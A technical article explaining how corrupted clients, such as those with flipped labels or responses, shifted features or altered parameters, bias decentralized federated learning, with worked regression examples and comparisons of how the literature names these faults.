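# Corrupted clients in decentralized federated learning: bit-flipping, out-of-distribution features and model-parameter corruption

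## How federated learning works without a server, and how a client can go wrong

Federated learning trains one model on data held by many separate machines, without moving the data. The machines, called clients, may be phones, sensors or hospital computers, and a central server usually coordinates them. The server sends the current parameters to every client. Each client computes the gradient of the loss on its own data (the direction in parameter space in which the model's error rises fastest) and sends back either that gradient or parameters it has already adjusted. The server averages what it receives, updates the model and starts the next round.

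Decentralized federated learning removes the server. Clients send their parameters directly to a few other clients, their neighbours, and each client does its own averaging. Wu, Huang and Wang (2022), in *Network Gradient Descent Algorithm for Decentralized Federated Learning*, give three reasons for removing the server: an attacker who takes it over can reach every client, training stops when it stops, and it needs enough bandwidth to communicate with every client. But without a server, no machine is in a position to check the clients. A corrupted client (some papers write "abnormal") is one whose data, computation or messages are wrong, by accident or by intent, and its errors go straight into its neighbours' models.

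### The two-step update

Suppose there are M clients, and client m has a loss L_m(θ), the average error on its own n observations of a model with parameters θ. Write θ(t, m) for the parameters that client m holds after round t. In each round it first averages its neighbours' parameters and then takes one gradient step:

θ̃(t, m) = Σ_k w_mk θ(t, k)

θ(t+1, m) = θ̃(t, m) − α ∇L_m(θ̃(t, m))

The weight w_mk is the share that client m gives to client k's parameters. It is zero if m receives nothing from k, and in the simplest scheme m splits its weight equally among the clients it receives from. The learning rate α sets the step size. The client evaluates the gradient ∇L_m at the average, which in Wu, Huang and Wang's version excludes its own previous estimate (w_mm = 0). *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same two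 steps in its study of corrupted clients. Other designs differ slightly. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022), each client takes its gradient step first, then exchanges parameters and gives some weight to its own when averaging.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose three clients train a one-parameter model, y = θx plus noise, where the true value of θ is θ0 = 2. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore the noise and assume that the squared features average 1 on every client. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient at client m is θ − b_m, where b_m is the average of xy in its data. Clients 1 and 2 have b = 2, but client 3 has b = −2 because a fault called bit-flipping has reversed the sign of every response. Each client receives from the other two with weight ½ each, α is 0.25, and all three start at the correct value of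 2.

| Round | Client | Average of neighbours | Gradient at the average | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.625 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.625 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Only client 3 is wrong after one round, but every client is wrong after two, even though clients 1 and 2 have perfect data and their gradients pull them back towards 2. In round 3, client 1 will average the 1 from client 3 with the 1.625 from client 2, so part of the error now reaches it through a normal client. This is one reason it is hard to locate the source of a fault from the messages alone.

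If the rounds continue, clients 1 and 2 settle at 0.91 and client 3 at 0.18. Their mean is 2/3, which is what least squares would give on the pooled data, since (2 + 2 − 2)/3 = 2/3. A smaller learning rate makes the clients agree more closely, but on the wrong number. With α = 0.01, they settle at 0.676, 0.676 and 0.649. Including each client's own estimate in the average with weight ⅓ doesn't help much either. Clients 1 and 2 are then at 1.75 after round 2 instead of 1.625, but the mean still ends at 2/3.

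For linear regression, Wu, Huang and Wang proved that the updates converge on any network if each client has more observations than parameters and α is small enough. The proof doesn't assume correct data, so convergence is not evidence that the clients' data are correct.

### The network as a graph

In a graph of the network, each client is a node, and an arrow runs from client k to client m if m receives parameters from k. A client's in-degree, D, is the number of arrows that arrive at it. In the example, D is 2 for every client.

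The arrows that leave a client determine how much weight the rest of the network puts on it. In a star, where every outer client receives only from the hub, the hub's parameters carry a total weight of M − 1, and a corrupted hub spoils every client's model. Wu, Huang and Wang measure this imbalance as the mean squared distance from 1 of the total weight that each client carries. It is zero for a circle in which each client receives from the next D clients. It averages 1/D − 1/(M − 1) for a network in which each client picks D sources at random, and it is (M − 2)²/(M − 1) for a star. With ten clients, the random network averages 0.39 when D = 2, and the star has an imbalance of 7.1.

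The corrupted fraction ϱ is the share of all clients that are corrupted, ⅓ in the example. Wu and colleagues assume that it is below one half. He and colleagues argue that in a decentralized network, the weight that clients that may send anything have at each normal client matters, not their overall share. One such client with a large weight at every normal client can do more damage than many with small weights.

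Even when most clients are normal, some of them can have mostly corrupted neighbours. If 20 of 100 clients are corrupted at random (ϱ = 0.2) and each client receives from 5 others (D = 5), each normal client has about a 5.5% chance that at least three of its neighbours are corrupted. About four of the 80 normal clients should therefore have a corrupted majority. With 30 neighbours, the chance of a corrupted majority falls below one in a million. A rule that relies on most neighbours being normal, such as a median, can therefore fail for a few clients at D = 5 and be safe at D = 30 on the same data.

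### What is lost without a server

A server receives every update and can compare each with all the others. Without a server, no machine receives every update, so each client has only its neighbours' messages and its own data to rely on.

He and colleagues construct a network in which a single corrupted client can prevent any algorithm from reliably finding the right answer. Two groups, A and B, each contain n fully connected clients. Every client holds a number, 0 or 1, and they must all agree on the average. One link joins the groups, and the corrupted client has a link to each. Everyone in A holds 0. In the first case, everyone in B also holds 0, but the corrupted client pretends to be the entrance to a third group that looks just like B except that its clients hold 1. The right answer is 0. In the second case, everyone in B holds 1 and the corrupted client simulates a group that holds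 0, so the right answer is ½. Group A receives the same messages in both cases, so no algorithm can give the right answer in both. The corrupted client is one of 2n + 1 clients and controls only two links. A server connected directly to every client would avoid this problem, because one false value among 2n others barely changes the average.

That leaves the client with only its own data to check its neighbours' parameters against, and it often has too little. In their simulations, Wu, Wang and colleagues give each of 100 clients 100 observations with which to estimate 50 parameters. By the standard formula for least squares with independent normal features and unit noise, a client working alone would have an expected squared error of 50/49, or about 1.02. Pooling all 10,000 observations, if all were sound, would reduce this to about 0.005. The client therefore has good reason to use its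 neighbours' parameters, but only an imprecise estimate of its own to test them against.

### Legitimate differences, and the benchmark

Normal clients' data also differ. One hospital sees older patients than another, and one phone holds photographs of dogs while another has mostly cats. These legitimate differences between normal clients' data distributions are called heterogeneity. Wu and colleagues allow the distributions of the features x and the responses y to vary from client to client, but require the distribution of y given x to be the same for all normal clients.

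Under this definition, heterogeneity can change the slope of a client's gradient, while corruption moves the point where the gradient is zero. In the one-parameter model, if a fourth client has features twice as large, its squared features average 4 and its gradient is 4θ − 8. This gradient is steeper than the others', so the client pulls θ more strongly, but it is still zero at θ = 2. The gradient of client 3, which is corrupted, is θ + 2, which has the normal slope but is zero at θ = −2.

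Wu and colleagues' definition of a normal client is stricter than some. The definition used by He and colleagues only bounds how far normal clients' gradients stray from their average, in mean square, so normal clients can have somewhat different best parameters. A client with a mildly different relation between x and y would count as normal under that definition, but Wu and colleagues would class it as corrupted. Results proved under one definition therefore don't automatically hold under the other.

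The oracle estimator is the benchmark for how well a method could possibly have done. It minimizes the loss over the normal clients' data alone, and in the three-client example it is 2. Computing it requires knowing which clients are corrupted, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real network. Leaving out the corrupted clients would lose little accuracy. At the simulation sizes above, having 80 clients instead of 100 raises the expected squared error only from about 0.0050 to 0.0063.

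### Byzantine clients and clients with bad data

The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which studies how computer systems can survive components that send conflicting information to different parts of the system. In the paper's example, generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, and some of them are traitors. If a commander tells one lieutenant to attack and another to retreat, a lieutenant who compares orders with the other cannot tell whether the commander or his colleague is lying. The paper shows that if traitors can send any message they like, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

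Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, applied the idea to model training. They assumed a reliable server and some workers that may send any vector in place of a gradient, with full knowledge of what the others send. They first showed that a single such worker can defeat averaging, or any other fixed weighted sum in which every worker has a non-zero weight, by sending a vector that cancels the others' contributions and sets the total to any chosen value. Later work makes much the same assumptions. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, a 2025 paper on training with a server, Byzantine clients may submit any gradient and any loss value.

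With a server, each worker has only one recipient, so the conflicting orders of the original story cannot occur, but they become possible again when the server is removed. Suppose client 3 in the example is Byzantine, meaning that it may send any message, including different messages to different neighbours. At the start of round 2, clients 1 and 2 both have the value 2. If client 3 sends 18 to client 1 and −22 to client 2, their averages become 10 and −10.

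The faulty client 3 of the worked example could not do this. Its fault was data corruption, meaning that it followed the protocol correctly but on wrong data. Its message was always ¾ of the average it had received plus ¼ of −2, so it lay between the two, and both neighbours got the same number. Extreme enough data would produce extreme messages, but the client still wouldn't tailor them to each recipient. In message corruption, the gradient or the parameters that a client sends have been altered, whatever the state of its data. The alteration need not be deliberate, since a defective transmitter could, for example, reverse the sign of everything it sends. Usage in the literature is looser. Blanchard and colleagues list stalled processes and biased samples among the practical causes of Byzantine failures, although a biased sample is a fault in the data.

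Wu and colleagues consider only data corruption. All clients in their model follow the protocol, and in their main simulations the corruption affects the responses, the features or the parameter that generates the data. As a corrupted client's sample grows, its local estimate converges to some θ_m different from θ0, so more data brings the estimate closer to the wrong value.

The available defences depend on the kind of client one assumes. A client that follows the protocol will also run any check on itself that the protocol contains, such as taking smaller steps when its gradient looks too large. A Byzantine client can skip the check or falsely report that it passed. A guarantee against Byzantine clients also covers bad data, since a Byzantine client could send exactly what bad data would have produced. But such a guarantee has to hold against the worst possible message, which a client with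 reversed labels will rarely send.

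## The kinds of client corruption and the different things their names mean

Researchers use the same names for different client faults. "Bit-flipping" can mean reversing the sign of a client's responses, its gradient or its parameters, or changing single bits in the computer's memory. "Model corruption" can refer to corruption of the client's data or of the numbers it sends. It is easier to sort the faults by where the error enters the client's work and then name them.

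A client computes a gradient from its features and responses, and uses the gradient to update the parameters that it stores and sends. An error in the features, the responses or the relation between them is data corruption, shown in the first three rows of the table. An error in the gradient or the parameters is message corruption, shown in the last two rows. The accidents and forms of coordination in the table are examples.

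| Where the error enters | Typical alteration | Names in use | A possible accident | A possible coordinated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses or labels | Y becomes −Y, or class 3 becomes class 6 | Bit-flipping, label-flipping | One site codes the outcome the opposite way | Attackers choose together which labels to flip |
| Features | X becomes 0.7X + V | Out-of-distribution features, added noise | A sensor loses its calibration | Attackers plant the same pattern in many clients' images |
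| Relation between features and responses | The data follow θ_c instead of θ0 | Model-parameter corruption | A site records a different outcome under the same name | Attackers fabricate data from one agreed θ_c |
| Computed gradient | g becomes −g, or random noise | Sign-flipping, bit-flipping, Gaussian attack | The client's software has a sign error | Attackers all send one jointly computed gradient |
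| Stored or sent parameters | θ becomes −θ, random values, or values with changed bits | Sign-flipping, bit-flipping, random-parameters attack | A memory or transmission error changes some bits | Attackers send the same false model to a neighbour they share |

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, also divide attacks broadly into those on the training data and those on the parameters, but they don't apply the division consistently. They define flipping signs as an attack on parameters, but give "sign flipping" as an example of an attack on data when they compare defences. They also propose an attack that fits none of the five rows, in which a client lies about how many observations it has so that the server gives it more weight. This wouldn't work in the decentralized scheme described above, where each client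 splits its weight equally among its neighbours whatever they claim.

### Accident or intent, alone or together

Most work on these faults calls them attacks, but many have innocent causes. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek et al., 2024) argues that data faults are more frequent, more severe and harder to detect when training takes place on or near the devices that collect the data, because those devices have limited resources and no one holds all the data. Federated learning therefore rules out the inspection that is possible when several machines share one dataset only to divide the computation.

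An attacker can imitate any of the accidents, so the form of an error doesn't reveal whether it was deliberate. An attacker can also choose when to corrupt its updates. In one attack in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026), the corrupted workers behave honestly for 50 iterations before they deviate. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (Xia, Yu and Li, 2025), the simulated corrupted clients attack for the first 600 of 1,000 rounds and then stop. Accidental faults can also come and go, but their timing doesn't depend on whether a defence has come to trust the client.

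Coordination is hard to recognize because clients can agree without colluding. Shi and colleagues describe attackers who collude by sending nearly identical updates, and some defences look for this similarity. FoolsGold, a rule for training with a server, gives low weight to updates that point in almost the same direction. But if the same fault reverses the responses on twenty clients, all twenty pull towards −θ0. In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, every client with model-parameter corruption has the same wrong parameter. A neighbour could not tell this agreement from collusion. By contrast, clients that each add independent noise disagree with one another, and much of their error cancels in an average.

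### Three corruptions, defined exactly

Wu and colleagues simulate a linear regression, Y = Xᵀθ0 + ε, with standard normal noise ε and p = 50 features. The true parameter θ0 has ones in its first ⌊0.2p⌋ = 10 coordinates and zeros in the rest. They then alter all the data on the corrupted clients in one of three ways:

- Bit-flipping replaces each response Y by −Y and leaves the features alone.
- Out-of-distribution features replace X by 0.7X + V, where the entries of V are independent and uniform on (0, 1). The responses stay as they were.
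- Model-parameter corruption generates the responses from θ_c instead of θ0, where θ_c has ones only in its first ⌊0.1p⌋ = 5 coordinates.

Suppose the first ten features of an observation add up to 3, the first five of them add up to 1, and the noise is 0.2. The correct response is 3.2. Bit-flipping changes it to −3.2, and model-parameter corruption changes it to 1.2. Out-of-distribution features leave the response at 3.2 but raise the sum of the first ten features to about 7, because shrinking reduces the original 3 to 2.1 and the ten uniform entries add 5 on average. The true parameter would then predict about 7 instead of the recorded 3.2.

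In this last case, the corruption changes the features after the responses are fixed, so "out-of-distribution" is a slightly misleading name. A client whose features were unusual from the start, with responses that followed from them through θ0, would count as normal. The definition is also somewhat ambiguous, because V has no observation index. One V for a whole client would shift all its features by the same amount, while a new V for each observation would also add random scatter.

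Bit-flipping turns out to be a special case of model-parameter corruption here. Reversing the sign of the response gives

−Y = Xᵀ(−θ0) − ε,

and since normal noise is symmetric, −ε has the same distribution as ε. The altered data are exactly what a client would have if its true parameter were −θ0. So in these simulations bit-flipping and model-parameter corruption differ only in the wrong parameter: the first changes ten ones to minus ones, and the second changes five of them to zeros. The equivalence needs a linear model and symmetric noise, and if the model has an intercept, that has to change sign too. Out-of-distribution features don't reduce to a wrong θ in the same way. Even with a single fixed V, they leave behind a constant that a model without an intercept cannot fit.

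### Where the three came from

Wu and colleagues cite Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), Zhang and Wang (2024), and *ByMI* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on finding corrupted machines in a network with a server, as inspiration for these corruptions. *ByMI* uses the term "Byzantine machines" but defines them by their data. A machine is Byzantine if its observations come from a distribution other than P0, the distribution for normal machines. The paper leaves attacks on the transmission paths to later work, although one of its experiments replaces the gradients that machines send.

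Model-parameter corruption clearly comes from their regression simulation, which has 1,000 worker machines with 200 observations each. The true parameter in that simulation has ones in the first 10% of its coordinates and the wrong one has ones in the first 7%, so with 100 features they have ten and seven ones. Wu and colleagues kept the construction but made the error larger, so that half of the relevant features, instead of 30%, have no effect in a corrupted client's data.

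Qian and colleagues corrupt features in two ways. In the regression simulation, they replace x with 0.8x + 3v, where v is a unit vector built from uniform random numbers, and add 1 to every response. In the image experiments, they replace x with 0.7x plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 around a randomly chosen centre. They call only the image version an "out-of-distribution attack". Its x is a set of 20 summary features computed by a pretrained network, so the attack doesn't alter the pixels. Wu and colleagues' 0.7X + V seems to combine the two, with the scaling from the image version and the uniform entries from the regression version. It is a cleaner test of faulty features than the regression version because it leaves the responses unchanged.

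Qian and colleagues have no counterpart to bit-flipping, so the name presumably came from one of the other two works. Wu and colleagues use label-flipping instead of bit-flipping in their own image experiments, and they credit label-flipping to Karimireddy, He and Jaggi.

### Four meanings of "bit-flipping"

In other recent papers, bit-flipping is a fault in the message a client sends. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* uses the same abbreviation as Wu and colleagues, BF, but for a worker that sends the negative of its gradient. Xia and colleagues describe bit-flipping as reversing the sign of the client's update, but their formula reverses the sign of the entire parameter vector. Their introduction also says they test label-flipping, while their experiments test bit-flipping. They credit the attack to a 2019 paper by Rakin, He and Fan whose title refers to a "progressive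 bit search", so the term's meaning has shifted from changing bits to changing signs. Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning*, use the same formula as Xia and colleagues, replacing θ with −θ, but call it sign-flipping.

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the literal meaning of bit-flipping and lists it as a separate attack from sign-flipping. Sign-flipping inverts every parameter of the client's update. Bit-flipping changes chosen bits in the binary form of the parameters, specifically the tenth bit in the experiments.

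The one-parameter example from the previous section shows how much the effects of the sign reversals differ. The true value is 2, the learning rate is 0.25, and a client with sound data has the gradient θ − 2. The table gives the value that client 3 would send after one step, depending on the average it has just computed and which quantity changes sign.

| What changes sign | Average of 0 | Average of 1 | Average of 2 |
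|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| The responses | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The gradient | −0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| The parameter it sends | −0.5 | −1.25 | −2 |

If training starts from 0, all three faults produce the same first message, so no test could distinguish them until the average moves. After that, the client with reversed responses keeps pulling towards −2. The client with a reversed gradient sends the correct value when the average is exactly 2, but otherwise it moves away from 2, for example from 1.9 to 1.875. The client that reverses the parameter sends a worse message the closer the network is to a correct answer other than zero.

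A reversed gradient is still zero on average at the true parameter, so a client that sends one has no gradient bias there. Wu and colleagues' theorems assume that every corrupted client's gradient bias exceeds some fixed positive amount. The theorems therefore cover bit-flipping as Wu and colleagues define it, but not when the term means reversing the gradient.

Some of the meanings coincide. If "update" means the change that a client makes in one gradient step, then reversing the update is the same as reversing the gradient. In the usual floating-point format, one bit holds the sign, so flipping that bit in every parameter replaces θ with −θ. Flipping any other bit changes the size of the number, and the change can be negligible or enormous depending on the bit.

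"Model corruption" is also ambiguous. Wu and colleagues use it to mean corruption of the parameter that generated the client's data, while the client's messages are honest. In Jiang and colleagues' random-parameters attack, the client discards its trained parameters and sends values drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, regardless of its data or what its neighbours sent. "Model poisoning" is a common general term for deliberate message corruption, but Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on "local model poisoning", by Fang and co-authors, when they introduce their setting of corrupted data.

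### Label-flipping

In classification, the counterpart of reversing a response is giving an example the wrong label. This idea is older than federated learning. According to *BadLabel* (2023), the first such attacks date from 2010, when Barreno and co-authors labelled harmless emails as spam to mislead a spam filter. Biggio and co-authors used the idea to attack support vector machines, a type of classifier, in 2011. For regression, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes how Jagielski and co-authors altered response values in 2018 to strengthen attacks that change the data. Wu and colleagues also cite the Jagielski paper for their setting.

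When two classes are coded −1 and +1, as in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), flipping a label means replacing Y by −Y. In logistic regression, this is again equivalent to replacing θ0 by −θ0. A two-class label also fits in a single bit, which may be why "bit-flipping" came to include changes to responses.

With more classes there is no single opposite, and researchers use different rules. For ten classes numbered 0 to 9:

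- *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) changes label ℓ to 9 − ℓ, so a 3 becomes a 6. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues do the same.
- *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* moves each label five places around the circle of digits, so a 3 becomes an 8.
- *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) moves each label by one place.
- Jiang and colleagues replace labels at random, and they alter only half of a corrupted client's data.

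With ten classes, the first three rules make every label wrong, and in the same way on every corrupted client. Random replacement spreads the errors over all the classes. The rule that reverses the order leaves the middle class unchanged when the number of classes is odd. With 43 classes, as in the traffic-sign dataset that Jiang and colleagues use, class 21 would keep its correct label.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* argues that label-flipping is a weak attack. It likens the fault to label smoothing, a standard technique that improves accuracy by making the training labels less certain. If so, a defence that does badly under label-flipping has failed against a weak attack. The comparison is loose, since smoothing normally spreads a little weight over all classes and flipping puts it all on one wrong class, but flipping can do little harm to a classifier. Suppose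 that a fifth of the clients flip every label and that all clients have similar images. Then four-fifths of the 3s still carry the label 3, and a flexible classifier will go on predicting 3. The counterpart in regression is to reverse the sign of the response, and doing this to a fifth of the responses pulls the average down to 0.6 of its correct value, because 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The results differ because a classifier only needs the correct label to remain the most common one, while least squares follows the average. The classifier loses this protection if the corrupted clients hold most of the images of some class, which can easily happen when clients' data differ.

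An attacker can also choose which labels to flip instead of flipping them all. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* considers an attacker who knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and who looks for the set of examples whose flipped labels would do the most damage. Finding the best set is intractable, so the attack approximates it. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), the attacker may flip a limited share of the labels under their control in each round, and chooses them for their effect on the gradient, for example to move the model towards parameters the attacker has chosen. This is close to message corruption because the attacker is steering the gradient, although each gradient is still calculated correctly from the labels supplied. The attacker cannot produce every gradient they might want, since the images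 are fixed and only some labels may change.

### Attacks crafted from other clients' messages

Most of the faults so far apply a fixed rule to a client's own data or message, but two standard attacks are built from what the normal clients send. Let ḡ be the average of the normal clients' gradients and σ their standard deviation in each coordinate. "A Little Is Enough" (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) sends ḡ − zσ with a small z, so that the false gradient stays within the normal clients' spread and doesn't look like an outlier. Inner-product manipulation (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2020) sends −εḡ, which shrinks the overall average or, if ε is large enough, reverses it. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) writes both as ḡ + ζa, where a is −σ in the first attack and −ḡ in the second, so that ε = ζ − 1. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues apply inner-product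 manipulation to parameters, since those are what clients exchange without a server. If two of a client's eight neighbours are malicious, ε = 0.5 reduces the neighbours' average to 0.625 of the normal clients' average, and ε = 100 turns it into −24.25 times that average. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* searches for the best multiplier in both attacks. The names of these attacks aren't used consistently either. Jiang and colleagues implement "A Little Is Enough" by adding small random noise to a client's own parameters, which requires no knowledge of the other clients. A client whose only fault is reversed responses lacks the knowledge that the formulas above require, and it doesn't try to avoid notice.

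## How each corruption shifts a client's gradient and estimate

The harm a corrupted client does depends on how strongly its data pull the shared parameters and toward what values. Wu and colleagues test the three data corruptions on a linear regression that is simple enough to work out both by hand. It has 100 clients with 100 observations each, 50 standard normal features, no intercept, and a θ0 of ten ones and forty zeros. The figures below are calculated from these definitions and, except where they concern noise, assume that a client has unlimited observations.

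### Bias as displacement times curvature

With half the squared error as the loss, one observation contributes the gradient X(Xᵀθ − Y). Its average over the data distribution of client m is

E[∇L_m(θ)] = S_m θ − c_m, where S_m = E[XXᵀ] and c_m = E[XY].

The client's own best parameter, θ_m, is the point where this average is zero, so θ_m = S_m⁻¹c_m and

E[∇L_m(θ)] = S_m(θ − θ_m).

The matrix S_m is the curvature of the loss. It determines how fast the gradient grows as θ moves away from θ_m, and it depends only on the features. For a normal client in this example, S_m is the identity matrix I and θ_m is θ0, so the expected gradient is simply θ − θ0. The gradient bias is the expected gradient at the true parameter:

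b_m = S_m(θ0 − θ_m).

The bias is therefore the client's displacement, θ0 − θ_m, multiplied by its curvature. It can be large because θ_m is far from θ0, but even a small displacement can produce a large bias if the curvature is high.

Wu, Huang and Wang define the loss without the factor ½ but omit the resulting factor of 2 from their update formula, so the gradients and learning rates here match theirs. Including the 2 would double every gradient and halve every limit on the learning rate.

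### Corrupted responses

Bit-flipping and model-parameter corruption leave the features alone, so the curvature stays at I and the bias equals the displacement.

Under bit-flipping, a client training alone would learn −θ0, so its gradient bias is 2θ0, a vector of ten twos and forty zeros with length 2√10, or about 6.3. Under model-parameter corruption, the client would learn θ_c, which has only five of θ0's ten ones. Its gradient bias is θ0 − θ_c, which has ones in the five missing positions and length √5, or about 2.2.

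Bit-flipping and model-parameter corruption leave a client's curvature the same as a normal client's, so the expected gap between the two clients' gradients is the same at every θ. Throughout training, it is 2θ0 for bit-flipping and θ0 − θ_c for model-parameter corruption. This depends on the clients having similar features. A client whose features are twice as large has four times the curvature, so reversing its responses gives a bias of about 25 instead of 6.3, although it would still learn −θ0.

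### Corrupted features

Out-of-distribution features replace X by X̃ = 0.7X + V and keep Y. Suppose that each observation has its own V. The entries of V average ½ and have variance 1/12, so each new feature has mean ½ and variance 0.49 + 1/12, or about 0.573. The curvature becomes

S = 0.573 I + 0.25 J,

where J is the 50 × 50 matrix of ones. V is unrelated to the responses, so E[X̃Y] is 0.7θ0, and the bias is Sθ0 − 0.7θ0. That works out at 2.37 for each of the ten relevant features and 2.5 for each of the other forty, and the length of the whole vector is about 17.5.

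Nearly all of the gradient's bias comes from the shift in the mean, which makes the true parameter's predictions about 5 too high. The gradient multiplies this error by each feature, and the features average ½, so the bias is about 2.5 in every coordinate, including those for features unrelated to the response.

Yet the client's own best parameter is fairly close to θ0, at a distance of 1.5. Its coefficients are about 0.99 for the relevant features and −0.23 for the others. Because the model has no intercept, the forty irrelevant features substitute for one. They all average ½, so small negative coefficients on them reduce the mean prediction from 5 to about 0.27.

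The bias is much larger than the displacement because it lies almost entirely in the direction where all 50 coefficients rise together, and the curvature there is high. The curvature in this direction is 0.573 + 50 × 0.25, or about 13.1, compared with 1 for a normal client. In every other direction it is 0.573. A bias of 17.5 in the high-curvature direction therefore corresponds to a displacement of only 17.5/13.1, or 1.34. The remaining bias of 0.36 lies in a low-curvature direction and corresponds to a displacement of 0.62. The total displacement is √(1.34² + 0.62²), or about 1.5.

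| Client | Best parameter on its own data | Distance from θ0 | Largest curvature | Length of gradient bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | θ0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bit-flipping | −θ0 | 6.3 | 1 | 6.3 |
| Model-parameter corruption | θ_c | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Out-of-distribution features | 0.99 ten times, −0.23 forty times | 1.5 | 13.1 | 17.5 |

Feature corruption has the largest bias and the smallest displacement. If each client instead draws a single V for all its observations, the figures for a typical client change moderately, to a bias of about 21, a largest curvature of about 17 and a distance from θ0 of about 1.7.

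The distance of 1.5 also assumes unlimited data. With 100 observations, the estimate of a client with corrupted features scatters around the wrong value it converges to, with a squared error of roughly 7, compared with about 1.02 for a normal client. The estimate is less precise because the corrupted features predict the response less well and vary less in most directions.

### Steps that overshoot

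A gradient step on the client's own data multiplies the difference between its estimate and its best parameter, θ_m, by I − αS_m. For a client with corrupted features, the factor in the steep direction is 1 − 13.1α. If α is above 2/13.1, or about 0.15, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots θ_m in that direction and lands further from it than the last.

The sum of the 50 coefficients is 10 at θ0 and 0.54 at the client's own best parameter. If the client starts from θ0 and takes steps on its own with α = 0.1, the sum goes from 10 to −2.4, 1.4 and 0.3, and then settles. With α = 0.2, it goes from 10 to −14.7 and then 25.2, and keeps growing in magnitude.

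A normal client can use a much larger learning rate. Its limit would be 2 with unlimited data, where the largest curvature is 1. With 100 observations of 50 features, the largest curvature in the sample is typically about (1 + √(50/100))² ≈ 2.9, by the standard large-sample approximation, so the limit falls to about 0.7. A learning rate of 0.3 would therefore work for a normal client but fail for one with corrupted features.

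In a network, the client starts every round from its neighbours' average, so its estimate doesn't depend only on its own steps. The convergence theorem of Wu, Huang and Wang requires α to be below 2 divided by the largest curvature at any client. One client with corrupted features therefore lowers this limit from about 0.7 to about 0.15 for every client. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. If 10% of the clients have corrupted features and averaging keeps all clients close together, the limit depends on roughly the average curvature, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 13.1 = 2.2, and is about 0.9.

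Even where the network converges, the overshoot can make the client send parameters farther from θ0 than its own best parameter. If its neighbours' average is exactly θ0 and α = 0.2, the client sends parameters 3.5 away from θ0, more than twice as far as its own best parameter. With α = 0.01 it moves only 0.17, compared with 0.06 under bit-flipping and 0.02 under model-parameter corruption.

### Bias compared with ordinary noise

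A normal client's gradient is zero at θ0 only on average. With 100 observations, each of the gradient's 50 coordinates has a variance of 1/100, so its length is typically √(50/100), or about 0.7. The bias is about 9 times this length under bit-flipping, 3 times under model-parameter corruption and 25 times under out-of-distribution features.

The corrupted clients' gradients are also noisier, because θ0 fits their data badly and leaves large residuals. With this noise included, their typical lengths are 7.8, 2.8 and 17.7, in the same order. All three are well above 0.7, but the margin depends on the sample size. With 10 observations per client, a normal client's noise would have a typical length of √(50/10) = √5, equal to the length of the model-parameter bias.

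These comparisons hold at θ0, which no client knows, and the first gradients are quite different if training starts from θ = 0. A normal client's expected gradient there is −θ0, and its noise has a typical length of 2.4 because the model does not yet explain any of the variation in the responses. Bit-flipping still produces a gap of 6.3, but the gap for model-parameter corruption, 2.2, is now about the size of the noise. The client with corrupted features is the hardest of the three to detect at the start, although its bias at θ0 is by far the largest. Its expected gradient is −0.7θ0, only 0.95 from a normal client's. At zero the model predicts zero for every input, so a shift in the inputs cannot yet cause a wrong prediction.

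In their regression simulation, Qian and colleagues compute gradients at θ = 0, where their feature corruption would be nearly invisible if it changed only the features. With 100 features, the expected gap from a normal machine's gradient would be about 0.6. They also add 1 to every response, which raises the gap to about 2.9.

### The pooled estimate

When α is small and the network is balanced, plain decentralized training ends close to the estimate that minimizes the loss over all clients' data together. If a share ϱ of the clients has the same corruption, with curvature S and bias b, setting the average gradient to zero gives a pooled estimate whose error is

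θ̂ − θ0 = −ϱ[(1 − ϱ)I + ϱS]⁻¹ b.

At ϱ = 0.1, bit-flipping shrinks the estimate to 0.8θ0, the average of nine parts θ0 and one part −θ0, for a squared error of 10 × 0.2² = 0.40. Model-parameter corruption reduces five of the ten coefficients to 0.9, for a squared error of 5 × 0.1² = 0.05. Out-of-distribution features lower the relevant coefficients to 0.90 and push the other forty to −0.11, for a squared error of 0.63. The sampling error with uncorrupted data is only about 0.005.

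Even the mildest of the three corruptions therefore produces ten times as much squared error as chance would. The corrupted data also add some scatter, which under bit-flipping raises the sampling error from 0.005 to about 0.023. This is still small compared with 0.40.

The order of the three changes with the corrupted fraction:

| Corrupted fraction ϱ | Bit-flipping | Model-parameter corruption | Out-of-distribution features |
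|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
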